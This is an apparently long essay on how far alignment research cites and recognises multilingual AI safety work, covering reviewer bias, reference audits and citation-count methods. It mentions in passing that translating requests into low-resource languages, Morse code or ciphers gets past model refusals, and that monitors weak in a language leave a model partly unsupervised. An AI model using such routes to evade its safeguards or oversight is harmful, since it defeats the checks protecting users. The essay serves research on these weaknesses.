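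*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* won the best-paper award at SoLaR, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop that Brown CS describes as an interdisciplinary meeting on ethics, fairness and safety. Yong, Menghini and Bach also had a talk in the programme. The judges ranked the paper above 120 other submissions, most of which were presumably not about languages. The award is therefore better evidence of interest outside language processing than acceptance to Findings, which would have required the approval of only a few specialist reviewers. However, it is only one award, and the judges represented a broader field than core alignment.

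*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), by Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, appeared at SoLaR the following year. They tested how vulnerable five models were to jailbreaks in the European Union's 24 official languages and recommended requiring developers to assess their models in several languages. Both papers address AI safety as a whole, and a workshop at a machine-learning conference gave them readers in machine learning.

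### Regional workshops, forums and company reports

The reviews contain a few safety papers from workshops devoted to the languages of one region. One is PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark from the 2025 workshop on Slavic languages. Another, from the BHASHA 2025 workshop on Indian languages, reports that 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi training examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues also include a paper from a workshop on Indian language data. Papers on regional languages can also appear at general conferences. For example, an Arabic dataset for testing safeguards was published as a long paper at NAACL 2025, the North American conference on language processing.

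Neither team searched workshop programmes systematically, and both warn that they probably missed regional work. Lemofouet and colleagues considered only studies written in English and in large databases. A proper count would require checking each year's abstracts from meetings such as AfricaNLP and ArabicNLP for safety topics.

The reference list allows a rough comparison between regions. All four of its works on the safety or truthfulness of models in African languages are preprints. Of its eight works on South-East Asian languages or Singaporean English, three were at EMNLP 2025, one was at a conference on AI-powered software and one was at a workshop. The contrast is suggestive, but if five of these twelve works had received venues at random, all four on African languages would have had none about 7 per cent of the time. Two of the four also date from 2026. A larger sample might show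 a real disadvantage for African languages, which would matter because the early studies found safeguards weakest in low-resource languages.

None of the three surveys covers the Alignment Forum or LessWrong. Yong and colleagues looked only at proceedings, and the other two teams accepted only papers and preprints. The figures so far therefore don't measure how often alignment researchers discuss multilingual safety on their own sites. To find out, someone could search both sites for a fixed list of terms, including the names of languages, and separate posts that present new work from those that just link to a paper. Votes and comments would show how readers received each post, but they would need to be compared with those of other posts from the same month, because the number of readers changes over time.

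AI companies also publish safety work in the reports that accompany their models. Yong and colleagues examined the top models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences. Of the 24 with a system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Companies may do such work without reporting it, and most of those models have since been replaced. But companies have good reason to report safety work they consider important, and these companies employ many alignment researchers. The omissions in 2025 are at least weak evidence that multilingual safety was a low priority for them.

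### How reviewers treat work on one language

Suppose a researcher submits a careful study of refusals in Hausa. A reviewer may object that the results might not hold in other languages. The same objection applies to a study in English, but reviewers are less likely to raise it. To satisfy the reviewer, the researcher would have to find speakers of other languages or rely on machine translation, and the paper would cover each language in less depth.

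ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that reviews papers for ∗ACL conferences, includes the complaint that an approach was "tested only on [not English]" in its list of common reviewing errors. According to its guidance, English-only research has the same limitation, and work on any single language can have practical and theoretical value. It also warns reviewers against rejecting a topic as too niche, since a main-conference paper can make a large contribution to a narrow subfield. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report problems with reviews to the area chair, who oversees reviewing for a group of papers.

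The organisers evidently thought the problem common enough to need a rule. *ACL’23 Peer Review Process*, a tutorial for reviewers, had already given the choice between English and another language as an example of implicit bias. But neither document shows how often reviewers make the mistake.

*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure language bias in 15,645 reviews of language-processing papers. It defines negative bias as devaluing research because of the language studied, or requiring another language, usually English, when the paper's aims don't call for it. Under this definition, a reviewer can fairly ask for more languages if a paper claims its method works for all languages, but not if it claims only to study Korean. Experts labelled 529 review passages using this definition. The researchers compared six language models on these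 passages and had the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label the full set.

| Languages studied | Reviews | With any bias | With negative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One other language | 676 | 14.8% | 10.5% |
| Several, at least some named | 1,913 | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Several, none named | 595 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The percentages for negative bias were calculated from the study's counts. The rest of the bias is positive, meaning that a reviewer praises the choice of language without engaging with the research. If reviewers judge independently, a paper with three reviews would have about a 28 per cent chance of receiving at least one negatively biased comment when it is on one language other than English, and about a 1 per cent chance when it is only on English.

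The most common form of negative bias, at 62 per cent of the cases the experts found, was a demand for results in more languages than the paper claimed to cover. Other reviewers dismissed the work's impact, asked why the authors had chosen the language, or insisted on results in English.

The size of the contrast depends partly on whether papers name the languages they study. Yong and colleagues found that 50.6 per cent of English-only safety papers never mention that they study English, whereas every paper on other languages names them. Reviewers are unlikely to question a choice of language that a paper doesn't mention. In Barkhordar and colleagues' data, multilingual papers that don't name their languages attracted almost no biased comments. They caution that their classifier saw only titles, abstracts and reviews, so it may have missed some bias against these papers.

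Other limitations affect the comparison more. The model's labels are imperfect, and it has more chances to raise false alarms in reviews that discuss language a lot. The study also covers all of language processing and gives no separate figures for safety. Most importantly, the public reviews are mainly of accepted papers, so the study can't show how often biased comments lead to rejection. If they often do, such comments are more common among all submissions than the table shows.

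Multilingual safety papers may be more exposed than most to negative bias from reviewers, because many of them introduce tests. Barkhordar and colleagues found negative bias in 2.19 per cent of reviews of papers that present data or benchmarks, compared with 0.66 per cent for papers on new models. Of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, 86 per cent only benchmarked models and proposed no training method. The risk from presenting a benchmark can't be added to the risk from studying a particular language, because benchmark papers are also more likely to concern a particular language.

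Reviewers' apparent tolerance for breadth may also help explain why most languages appear only in large groups. Yong and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer papers on many languages to papers on one, and the lower rate of bias for several named languages is consistent with this. A simpler explanation is that machine translation makes it easy to add languages to an existing English test, so authors might do so whatever reviewers think.

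Papers that combine multilingual work with safety could face a further disadvantage. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, argue that researchers have in mind a standard experiment, "square one", that tests a common type of model on English data and scores it for accuracy. In their view, the field rewards papers that depart from it in one respect, such as using more languages or examining fairness, and discourages papers that depart in several.

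A study of 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021 found that almost 70 per cent evaluated models only on English. It also found that 13.9 per cent contributed to multilinguality, 11.7 per cent to interpretability and 6.3 per cent to fairness. At most four papers, or fewer than 1 per cent, combined two or more of these three areas, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

Ruder and colleagues didn't study safety, and fairness is only a partial substitute for it. But Yong and colleagues see the same pattern in safety research, where people tend to work on either safety or multilinguality. The count includes only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers rejected papers that combined dimensions or authors never wrote them. Authors may have avoided such papers because a second dimension means more experiments in a paper of the same length.

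## Whether core alignment work cites multilingual safety papers

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often core alignment work cites multilingual safety papers. A search in October 2026 found only related studies. *Cross-Lingual Citations in English Papers* (Saier, Färber and Tsereteli, 2021) analysed more than a million English papers from three disciplines for citations to papers in other languages, but most multilingual safety papers, including the two from October 2023, are in English. For their statistical survey of AI safety, Juric and colleagues searched eleven areas, from reward hacking to AI policy, none of which concerned languages.

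The little available evidence comes from reference lists. One prominent 2025 research agenda cites no multilingual safety papers, and its 2026 successor cites at least one.

### How to audit a reference list

In a reference-list audit, someone counts the multilingual safety papers in a document's references. The auditor should choose the documents by a stated rule before looking at their references, since anyone who has already seen a few lists can pick the ones that suit an argument. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) names 13 earlier agendas and surveys that it drew on, including some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. An auditor could use all but the two from 2021, which are too old to cite work from October 2023 or later.

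A search for "multilingual" alone will miss some relevant references. It helps to check for known papers too, and the 48 works on multilingual safety and low-resource languages that Lemofouet and colleagues cite are a good start. Policy documents often have no separate reference list, so the auditor also has to check footnotes and links, then remove duplicates.

Each citation then goes into one of three groups:

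- Use: the citing researchers build on the paper's method, data or results, for instance by testing an automated judge on its translated prompts.
- Discussion: they report what the paper found and comment on it.
- Passing mention: they attach the paper to a general statement, such as that models are vulnerable to jailbreaks.

It also matters whether the citing document and the cited paper share an author, because a self-citation is weaker evidence that other researchers have noticed the paper.

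The results give two rates. The document rate is the share of documents that cite at least one multilingual safety paper, and the reference rate is the share of all references that are multilingual safety papers. They can move in opposite directions, as in this invented comparison of ten agendas from 2024 with ten from 2026, each with 100 references:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents citing at least one | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
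| References to multilingual safety papers | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |

In 2024, one agenda with a chapter on languages contains all 30 references, and the other nine have none. By 2026 that chapter is gone, but eight agendas cite one paper each. A reader who saw only the reference rate would conclude that interest had fallen by almost three quarters, although far more of the writers now know the subject exists. The document rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts a passing mention the same as a whole chapter. It also favours long documents, which have more chances to cite at least one such paper.

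### The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 Singapore Consensus has 148 numbered references, of which 143 are distinct. In a count made in October 2026, none of them was a multilingual safety paper, so both rates are zero for this document. The word "multilingual" occurs once, where Song and colleagues explain why it is hard to filter training data from the internet.

This zero is less striking than it sounds. If a typical agenda of this sort devoted a given share of its references to multilingual safety, and each reference were an independent draw, the chance of finding none would be:

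chance of none = (1 − share)^143

share of 1%: 0.99^143 = 24%

share of 3%: 0.97^143 = 1%

References aren't independent of one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a usual share of 3 per cent is unlikely, while 1 per cent fits the result well enough. It is also unclear what share to expect. About a quarter of the safety papers at language-processing venues cover a language other than English, but the Consensus also deals with computer hardware, formal proofs, incident reporting and other subjects on which there is no multilingual work to cite. Only four of its references are mainly about jailbreaks through prompts. If one jailbreak paper in ten were multilingual, a random choice of four would include none 66 per cent of the time.

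In the Consensus, Song and colleagues write that testers often discover a model's weaknesses only after its release, and give the example of a system that provided instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code. Either of the October 2023 papers on low-resource languages would have illustrated the point just as well. The Morse code example comes from a paper on ciphers that shares five authors, including Wang and Tu, with *All Languages Matter*. Song and colleagues also cite a test of models' honesty whose authors include Menghini, who co-wrote *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They thus knew some work by people who have published on multilingual safety, but cited their papers on other subjects.

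The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists four persistent challenges in benchmarking. One is to develop benchmarks that test safety "across many languages", for which it cites "Deng et al., 2024", evidently the study of multilingual jailbreaks. This is a passing mention, since it doesn't describe what Deng and colleagues found. But it has more weight than a mention in an ordinary introduction, because it supports a research priority that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries had a chance to comment on.

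The language priority shouldn't be given too much weight, because it appears only as one item in a list later in the 2026 edition. The edition opens with a summary of the most urgent research directions in seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and loss of control, and that summary doesn't mention languages.

The citation may also have come from one of the paper's own authors. The 2026 contributors include Zhang Wenxuan of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and the cited paper's second author is named Wenxuan Zhang. No one of that name contributed to the 2025 edition. If this is the same person, a specialist in multilingual safety took part in the meeting and the other contributors accepted the point, which is a different form of recognition from being read by researchers with no connection to the paper.

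A footnote in the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief describes multilingual safety as a shared international research priority in the Singapore Consensus, but it links to the 2025 edition, which contains no such priority. The description does fit the 2026 edition, which came out in the same month as the brief and had the Forum's Chris Meserole on its steering committee, so the link may point to the wrong year.

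### Two longer documents

According to the same footnote, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* flags multilingual safety as underdeveloped. There is no complete count of the multilingual papers in the report's references, so their share is unknown. A change in scope would also complicate a comparison with the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bias is a natural place to discuss how models treat speakers of different languages. If the newer edition cited fewer multilingual papers, the cause could be its narrower scope rather than a lower opinion of the papers.

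The 2026 writing group includes Richard Moulange, a co-author of *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*. At least one writer therefore knows the subject well, so complete ignorance of it would be an unlikely explanation for an absence of citations.

The other long document, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), is older. It sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, mainly to help junior researchers and newcomers find a subject. If such a document leaves out multilingual safety, fewer people will study it. The main text runs to about 100 pages, and there is again no complete count of the very long reference list. The agenda first appeared in April 2024, six months after the two early papers, and a journal published it that September. It came late enough to cite the first multilingual jailbreak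 studies but before most of today's literature, so it can only show how things stood at the beginning.

Even full counts for all four documents would reveal limited information about the field, because the same people worked on them. Stephen Casper was a major contributor to the 2024 agenda, belonged to the writing group of the 2026 safety report, coordinated the writing of the 2025 Consensus and was a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus. Yoshua Bengio had a senior role in all four. If the documents all ignored multilingual work, that would partly reflect the reading habits of a small group. An audit of the field should include agendas by people outside that group.

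Documents of this kind also cite other surveys instead of original papers. Song and colleagues repeatedly refer to the 2025 safety report, and they cite a survey for jailbreaks through prompts. A multilingual paper may therefore have influenced a survey but be missing from the references of a later document that cites that survey. This would be less of a problem in an audit of research papers, which cite original work more often.

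### The list of 200 alignment papers

Another sign of recognition would be the inclusion of multilingual papers on lists of the field's important works. Two doctoral students in social science at Columbia University have published one such list for comment. Their forum post, *What holds AI safety together?*, maps a co-author network based on 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

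They compiled the list by hand to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. They started from landmark papers, followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and looked up prominent researchers on Google Scholar. They then compared the result with four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, the recommended materials of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Boaz Barak's course at Harvard, and the references in Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety.

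Several commenters thought 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS, a mentorship programme for alignment research, had contributed to about 185 papers by itself. He thought that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500, and that many of the added papers would be missing from the original list. Another commenter advised the students to be less selective about quality and about what counts as safety, and to see whether the results changed. The students agreed that this would be an important check and said they planned to do it eventually. They had considered selecting papers by keyword, but feared that this would distort the picture of a fragmented field whose members come from many disciplines.

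The commenter also objected that the list rests on an unstated criterion, which is what readers of LessWrong and a few prominent teachers treat as canonical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, the commenter noted. Even a strict filter would leave far more papers than the list contains. The students replied that every sample of this kind is opinionated, which was why they had asked for comments, and they invited suggestions to balance it.

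The criterion is a defect in a study of co-authorship to the extent that it leaves out parts of the network, but it is almost an advantage in a study of standing, which is roughly a matter of what influential people treat as canonical. A multilingual safety paper on this list would have recognition among alignment researchers. A paper's absence would mean little, because a canon of 200 papers over eleven years leaves out nearly everything, and multilingual papers could compete only for the places given to work from late 2023 onwards. The larger list that the commenters proposed would better show whether alignment researchers accept multilingual safety as part of their field. It would include many papers by beginners that no one considers landmarks.

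Anyone can easily check this because the list is public. The check should cover all 200 titles, plus the abstracts of papers on jailbreaks, refusals and evaluation, since these could be mainly about a second language without mentioning it in the title. The result should include the date, because the students planned to revise the list after receiving comments.

They had also considered analysing citations but decided against it. They saw no convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and they thought the meaning of a citation was much more ambiguous than the meaning of a shared paper. Sorting citations into use, discussion and passing mention partly resolves this ambiguity.

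### Overlooked, or of little use to alignment researchers

If larger audits also find few citations, the reason may be that alignment researchers overlook the papers, or that they know about them but find them largely irrelevant to their own problems.

Yong and colleagues write that recent overviews of research challenges in language model safety, including the one by Anwar and colleagues, have centred on threats found in English-language models and have often overlooked multilingual aspects. They link this to the square one bias that Ruder and colleagues describe. Yong and colleagues work on multilingual safety themselves, and they do not count references to support their judgment. Even if they are right, the overviews may still cite some multilingual papers, because an overview could mention a multilingual jailbreak in one sentence and build all its research questions around English.

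The table of contents of Anwar and colleagues' agenda gives some support to the charge of oversight. The heading "Finetuning Misgeneralizes in Unpredictable Ways" describes fairly well a model that learns to refuse a request in English but complies with it in another language. Other sections cover jailbreaks and biases in evaluations by language models. Multilingual research would fit under all of these, so it is relevant to at least part of the agenda.

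Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and they stress that an aligned system may still fail because of limited capabilities. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question in Hausa that it would refuse in English. If its Hausa is too poor for it to recognise the danger, the failure is due to limited capabilities, and better language training would be the remedy. If it understands the question but has only learned to refuse requests that look like its English training examples, the training has failed to produce the intended behaviour, which is an alignment problem under their definition.

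Most studies of refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, because both lead to the same harmful answer. An alignment researcher could reasonably pass over a paper that reports only that refusals are rarer in Hausa, but be very interested in one that shows why. The work of Shen and colleagues, who traced the problem to pre-training, is closer to the second kind. Yong and colleagues ask for more work of this kind. They want to know why training against toxic or biased output carries over to other languages while training to refuse does not, and they propose examining the model's inner workings and tracing its behaviour back to particular training examples. The tracing could use influence functions, a statistical method of estimating how much each training example affected an output. They cite a paper on the method by Grosse and others, which the 2025 Consensus also cites. But they know of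 very little work that has applied such methods to safety in several languages, so alignment researchers have few such papers to cite.

The Morse code passage suggests that alignment researchers may also seldom cite multilingual papers because other papers can illustrate the same point. Translating a request into a rare language, writing it in code, or hiding part of it in an image can each take it outside the range of a model's safety training. A writer who wants to make the general point needs only one example and may choose whichever comes to mind. Alignment researchers might therefore know the multilingual papers, consider them sound and relevant, and still seldom cite them.

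To tell these explanations apart, an auditor could count both a document's citations of multilingual papers and the passages where such a paper would be good evidence for a claim, for example that safety training fails on unfamiliar inputs. If a document has no such passages, the papers had little bearing on it. If it has ten and supports all of them with other work, the writers either didn't know the multilingual papers or preferred something else. Asking them which papers they knew would show which explanation is right. The 2025 Consensus has at least one such passage, so irrelevance alone doesn't explain why it cites no multilingual papers.

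### What the Frontier Model Forum asks for

The July 2026 brief is a useful test of relevance because it comes from developers and concerns the most severe kinds of misuse: advanced cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Forum gives several reasons why English-only tests are inadequate for these risks. Attackers don't work only in English and can translate a forbidden request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards. Much technical knowledge exists in other languages, so a test in English may underestimate what a model can tell someone who asks in Russian or Mandarin. AI agents can also come across hostile instructions, in the web pages and documents they act on, in a language that the screening software handles badly.

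Bengio and colleagues estimate in the 2026 safety report that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But weak safeguards in a language such as Amharic are more than a local problem, however few people speak the language or use AI, because they put every user of a model at risk, as Yong, Menghini and Bach argued in 2023.

The Forum's brief also cites the academic literature, and four of the eight works in its footnotes are multilingual safety papers. It cites *The Language Barrier*, by Shen and colleagues, and a 2026 study of why guardrails weaken across languages to support its central premise that safety can deteriorate outside English. It cites *All Languages Matter* and the 2025 LinguaSafe benchmark to support its estimate of how many languages the benchmarks cover.

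The brief is about multilingual evaluation, so its reference rate of 50 per cent is no surprise. It isn't core alignment work and doesn't belong in the same total as the Consensus. Combining the two would distort the audit by giving a pooled rate of 4 of 151 references, or 2.6 per cent, although the Consensus, the only alignment agenda of the two, cites nothing on the subject.

In the brief, the Forum confirms that the subject matters but finds weaknesses in the existing papers. It says many current benchmarks focus on toxicity, hate speech and child safety, with limited coverage of weapons and advanced cyber attacks. Many are translated from English, so they can miss harms that have no English equivalent. A translated benchmark may also be compromised if the English original has leaked into a model's training data.

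Most multilingual safety papers measure whether a model refuses, whereas for severe risks the Forum wants to measure uplift, meaning how much further a user gets with the model than without it. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of dangerous biology questions in Indonesian and 5 per cent in English. If the Indonesian answers contain nothing that an Indonesian web search wouldn't provide, the uplift is close to zero despite the large gap in refusals. Measuring uplift requires a baseline for each language and graders who are fluent in the language and expert in the relevant weapon or attack. Few academic teams have such graders, and the Forum lists their scarcity among the main obstacles.

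Multilingual safety is relevant to severe misuse, but the academic papers on it are less so. A team that builds tests for biological weapons can cite them to show that a problem exists, but will find few methods in them to adopt. Such teams would probably mention the papers in passing and sometimes discuss them, but rarely use them. The citations in the brief fit that pattern. The brief describes government exercises more fully, such as the joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

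Severe misuse is still a separate issue from whether a system pursues its intended goals, which the brief barely discusses. Its closest link to core alignment work is through automated judges. In the joint test, which used more than 6,000 translated prompts, a language model's judgments differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The Forum treats this as a grading problem. For alignment researchers it could be an oversight problem, since frontier developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. If the overseer misjudges text in Telugu, a model that writes in Telugu is partly unsupervised, even if nobody intended it. A paper that studied such failures directly would deserve more attention from alignment researchers than another comparison of refusal rates.

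### Whether developers test languages without citing the papers

Low citation would matter less if developers had learned from the papers anyway. The system cards that accompany new models are the obvious place to check. For each card, an auditor should record whether the company tested safety in several languages and whether it cited academic work on the subject.

| | Cites multilingual safety papers | Cites none |
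|---|---|---|
| Tests safety in several languages | The papers probably informed the tests | The company may have learned from the papers or developed its tests independently |
| Reports tests only in English | The company knows of the problem but hasn't acted, or hasn't reported it | No sign of influence |

In early 2025, only a handful of the leading developers reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming for their models. Yong and colleagues say Meta, Cohere and OpenAI had made concerted efforts, but describe the work as limited. Meta's report on Llama 3, for example, gave red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers then adapted the model for languages the tests hadn't covered, such as Indonesian.

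Evidence on citation is scarcer, and nobody seems to have counted the multilingual papers cited in OpenAI's and Anthropic's current system cards. Such a count would need careful interpretation, because system cards report a company's own tests and need not credit the research that inspired them. Cohere is an extreme case because three of the 2025 survey's five authors worked at its research laboratory, so its safety team could know the literature without citing it.

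Political commitments make the papers' influence harder to trace. The Forum says the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise a need for stronger multilingual capabilities and for more evaluations. A company that has added languages to its safety tests since then may be responding to academic papers, the commitments, customers in new markets or the governments that ran the joint tests. Comparing cards from before and after February 2026 would show whether testing had increased, but not why.

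Where the card cites a paper also matters. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, a citation of a multilingual paper in the safeguards chapter would show that the people who work on refusals and misuse had read it. Evidence about alignment researchers would be in the alignment assessment, for instance in whether the company checked for deception or deliberate underperformance in other languages.

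## How to judge a citation count

A multilingual safety paper can have hundreds of citations, which its authors may offer as proof of its standing, even if no alignment agenda mentions it. The count means little until someone compares it with the counts for similar papers and checks who is citing it.

### What makes a total large

Papers collect citations for many years, so older papers have an advantage, and differences between papers widen with time. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compared papers from the ten countries that publish most in natural language processing. One or two years after publication, papers from the most-cited of these countries averaged about 3.5 more citations than papers from the least-cited. After 15 years, the difference was about 23 citations.

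A paper's age should be counted from the day people could first read it. Deng and colleagues' jailbreak study and *All Languages Matter* are both officially dated 2024, but their preprints appeared in October 2023, so they have had most of a year longer to collect citations than papers first posted in mid-2024.

A large field has more authors who might cite a paper, but also more papers they could cite instead, so size alone doesn't raise the average citation count. Size mainly helps the few papers that almost everyone in the field cites. Growth also helps early papers. Yong and colleagues found a jump in safety papers on languages other than English in 2024, so the papers from October 2023 had many new papers that might cite them and few earlier papers to compete with.

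Venue and reputation also affect citation counts. Rungta and colleagues found that the median paper at ACL, EMNLP or NAACL had significantly more citations than the median paper in Findings or at smaller meetings. They also mention a 1965 study in which papers with many early citations tended to gain more later. A high total may therefore partly reflect a well-known co-author or an early prize, like the one for *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*.

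### Normalised counts

A normalised count adjusts for a paper's age and type:

normalised count = citations ÷ mean citations of papers of the same year and type

Suppose a conference paper from 2021 has 90 citations, and conference papers from that year average 120. Its normalised count is 90/120 = 0.75. Suppose also that a conference paper from 2024 has 48 citations, and the five papers in its comparison group have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 140, an average of 48. Its normalised count is 48/48 = 1.0. The newer paper has about half as many citations but has done better for its age.

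This paper has more citations than four of the five in its group, but its score is only 1.0 because the paper with 140 citations pulls up the mean. Dividing by the median, 30, would give 1.6. Citation counts are usually lopsided like this, so a paper's rank in its group is worth reporting too.

A paper's normalised citation count can change drastically depending on whether it is compared with workshop or conference papers. Yong, Menghini and Bach published their GPT-4 study at a workshop. Suppose it had 60 citations, and that papers from 2023 averaged 6 at workshops and 40 at conferences. Its normalised count would be 10 against workshop papers and 1.5 against conference papers. The workshop comparison is with papers that passed similar reviewing, but the conference comparison is more relevant to the study's standing among alignment researchers, who would probably read it alongside conference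 papers on jailbreaks.

### Matched comparisons

A matched comparison pairs each multilingual safety paper with an English-only paper of the same age, type and venue level. The ratio for each pair is the multilingual paper's citations divided by its partner's, and the result is the median ratio over all pairs. Here are five invented pairs:

| Pair | Multilingual paper | English-only partner | Ratio |
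|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 0.90 |
| C | 8 | 16 | 0.50 |
| D | 600 | 150 | 4.00 |
| E | 21 | 30 | 0.70 |

The median ratio is 0.70, so the typical multilingual paper has 30 per cent fewer citations than its partner. The multilingual papers have a higher average than the English-only ones (137 citations against 53) only because of pair D. Without that pair, the multilingual papers average 21.5 citations and their partners 29.

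Introductions to multilingual safety papers tend to cite the same early studies. Lemofouet and colleagues, for example, cite both of the jailbreak papers from October 2023. If those two have many times as many citations as the rest, the average for the whole subject will mostly reflect their counts. The median is a more useful guide for a student considering writing a multilingual safety paper, because her paper is unlikely to become as famous as those two.

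Five pairs are too few to support a conclusion. If language made no difference, the same side would still lead in at least four of the five 37.5 per cent of the time. With 40 pairs, the same side would lead in 27 or more only about 4 per cent of the time. Krasnodębska and colleagues published their review data in a public dashboard, which would provide a starting list of about that size.

The compiler should choose an English-only partner for each multilingual paper by a written rule, before looking at any citation counts. If several papers fit the rule, the compiler can use the median of their counts. The ratio can't be calculated when the partner has no citations, so it may be simpler to record which paper in each pair has more.

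Matching by venue level can also hide part of a disadvantage. Suppose biased reviewers keep good multilingual papers out of main conferences, and the papers end up in Findings, where they attract fewer citations. Comparing them with English-only papers in Findings would leave out the citations that the multilingual papers lost because of the reviewers. Matching only by age and type would include that loss, but also any real difference in quality. It is best to report both comparisons.

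### Partners for the papers of October 2023

*All Languages Matter* introduced the XSafety benchmark. Do-Not-Answer and XSTest are English-only safety benchmarks of nearly the same age as XSafety, and both appeared as preprints in August 2023. Do-Not-Answer is the closer match in venue level because it appeared in the Findings of EACL 2024, whereas XSTest was in the main programme of NAACL 2024.

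English-only jailbreak papers from ICLR 2024 are suitable comparisons for Deng and colleagues' study. One example is *AutoDAN*, whose preprint also dates from October 2023. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* should be compared with other papers from its own workshop, and separately with conference papers to show how much the venue matters.

The ratios for these pairs are unknown. A search in October 2026 found no citation counts for the papers that came from one index on one date. Counts from different indexes are a poor substitute. *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) reports that 62 to 80 per cent of the citations found only by Google Scholar came from documents in English, depending on the subject area, compared with 97 to 100 per cent of those that other indexes also found. A paper cited often in Chinese or Indonesian could therefore gain an advantage if its count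 came from Google Scholar and its partner's came from another index.

Some indexes are useless for counting citations. NLPExplorer, a search site for language-processing papers, shows no citations for *All Languages Matter*, although both Lemofouet and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum cite it. NLPExplorer's page for Bertie Vidgen, a co-author of XSTest, lists 23 papers and also shows no citations for any of them, so the zero is not due to the paper's multilingual subject.

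Semantic Scholar is a better choice, because Rungta and colleagues found the correct record there for 98.63 per cent of the papers in the ACL Anthology. Whoever does the comparison should first check that preprints and conference versions share a record, then download the full lists of citing papers for all pairs on the same day.

Invented references are a newer source of error in citation counts. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that, of more than 17,000 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, almost 300 cite at least one work that doesn't exist. An index can't credit such a reference to a real paper, even if the writer had one in mind. But these are fewer than 2 per cent of the papers, so they would hardly affect a matched comparison.

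### Who cites the paper

With the list of citing papers, a researcher can divide the total into citations by the paper's own authors, core alignment work, other multilingual safety papers, and everything else, which will mostly be general research on language processing. The figures in this example are invented:

| Source of the citations | Multilingual paper | English-only partner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
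| The paper's own authors | 12 | 10 | 1.20 |
| Core alignment work | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Other multilingual safety papers | 120 | 10 | 12.00 |
| Everything else | 64 | 110 | 0.58 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 1.33 |

The multilingual paper has a third more citations than the paper it is paired with, but only a fifth as many from core alignment work. It is a landmark in multilingual safety, but alignment researchers seldom cite it. Its total could double as more people enter that field, even if no more alignment researchers read it.

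A citing paper may belong in two rows. The 2025 survey shares two authors, Yong and Bach, with *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, so if the survey cites the earlier paper, the citation is both a self-citation and a citation from multilingual research. One solution is to assign each citing paper to the first row that fits, starting at the top of the table. This keeps authors from raising their own paper's standing in alignment research by citing it in an alignment paper.

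The row for core alignment work will usually contain small numbers, and indexes miss most forum posts. Both problems also affect the English-only paper in each pair, so with enough pairs, the ratio is more reliable than the count. Semantic Scholar labels citations as background, method or result. The method label could help find papers that build on a study, though someone would need to check a sample of the labels.

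Another sign of recognition for a benchmark is whether developers run it. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found that only a small fraction were used in developers' reports on new models or included in popular benchmark collections. If no developer reports a score on XSafety, the right comparison is again with English-only benchmarks of the same age, most of which probably go unused too.

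### Citation gaps by country

Rungta and colleagues took the 71,568 papers in the ACL Anthology in January 2022 and used Semantic Scholar to find out which of them cited one another. They then used a program to infer each paper's country from its authors' affiliations, but it found no country for 21 per cent of the papers. The program's answers fully matched a check by hand for 84.5 per cent of a random sample of 1,000.

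Among the ten countries with the most papers, the gap in average citations between the highest and the lowest grew from 6.31 to 15.11 over 21 years. Rungta and colleagues describe this as growing disparity, but the averages are running totals, which rise as papers age and the literature expands. The gap could therefore have widened even if every country had kept the same position relative to the others.

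The medians were closer together than the averages. In 2021, the median was 6 citations for papers from the United States, twice the median of 3 for papers from India. Rungta and colleagues think the averages differ more because the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have more of the very highly cited papers.

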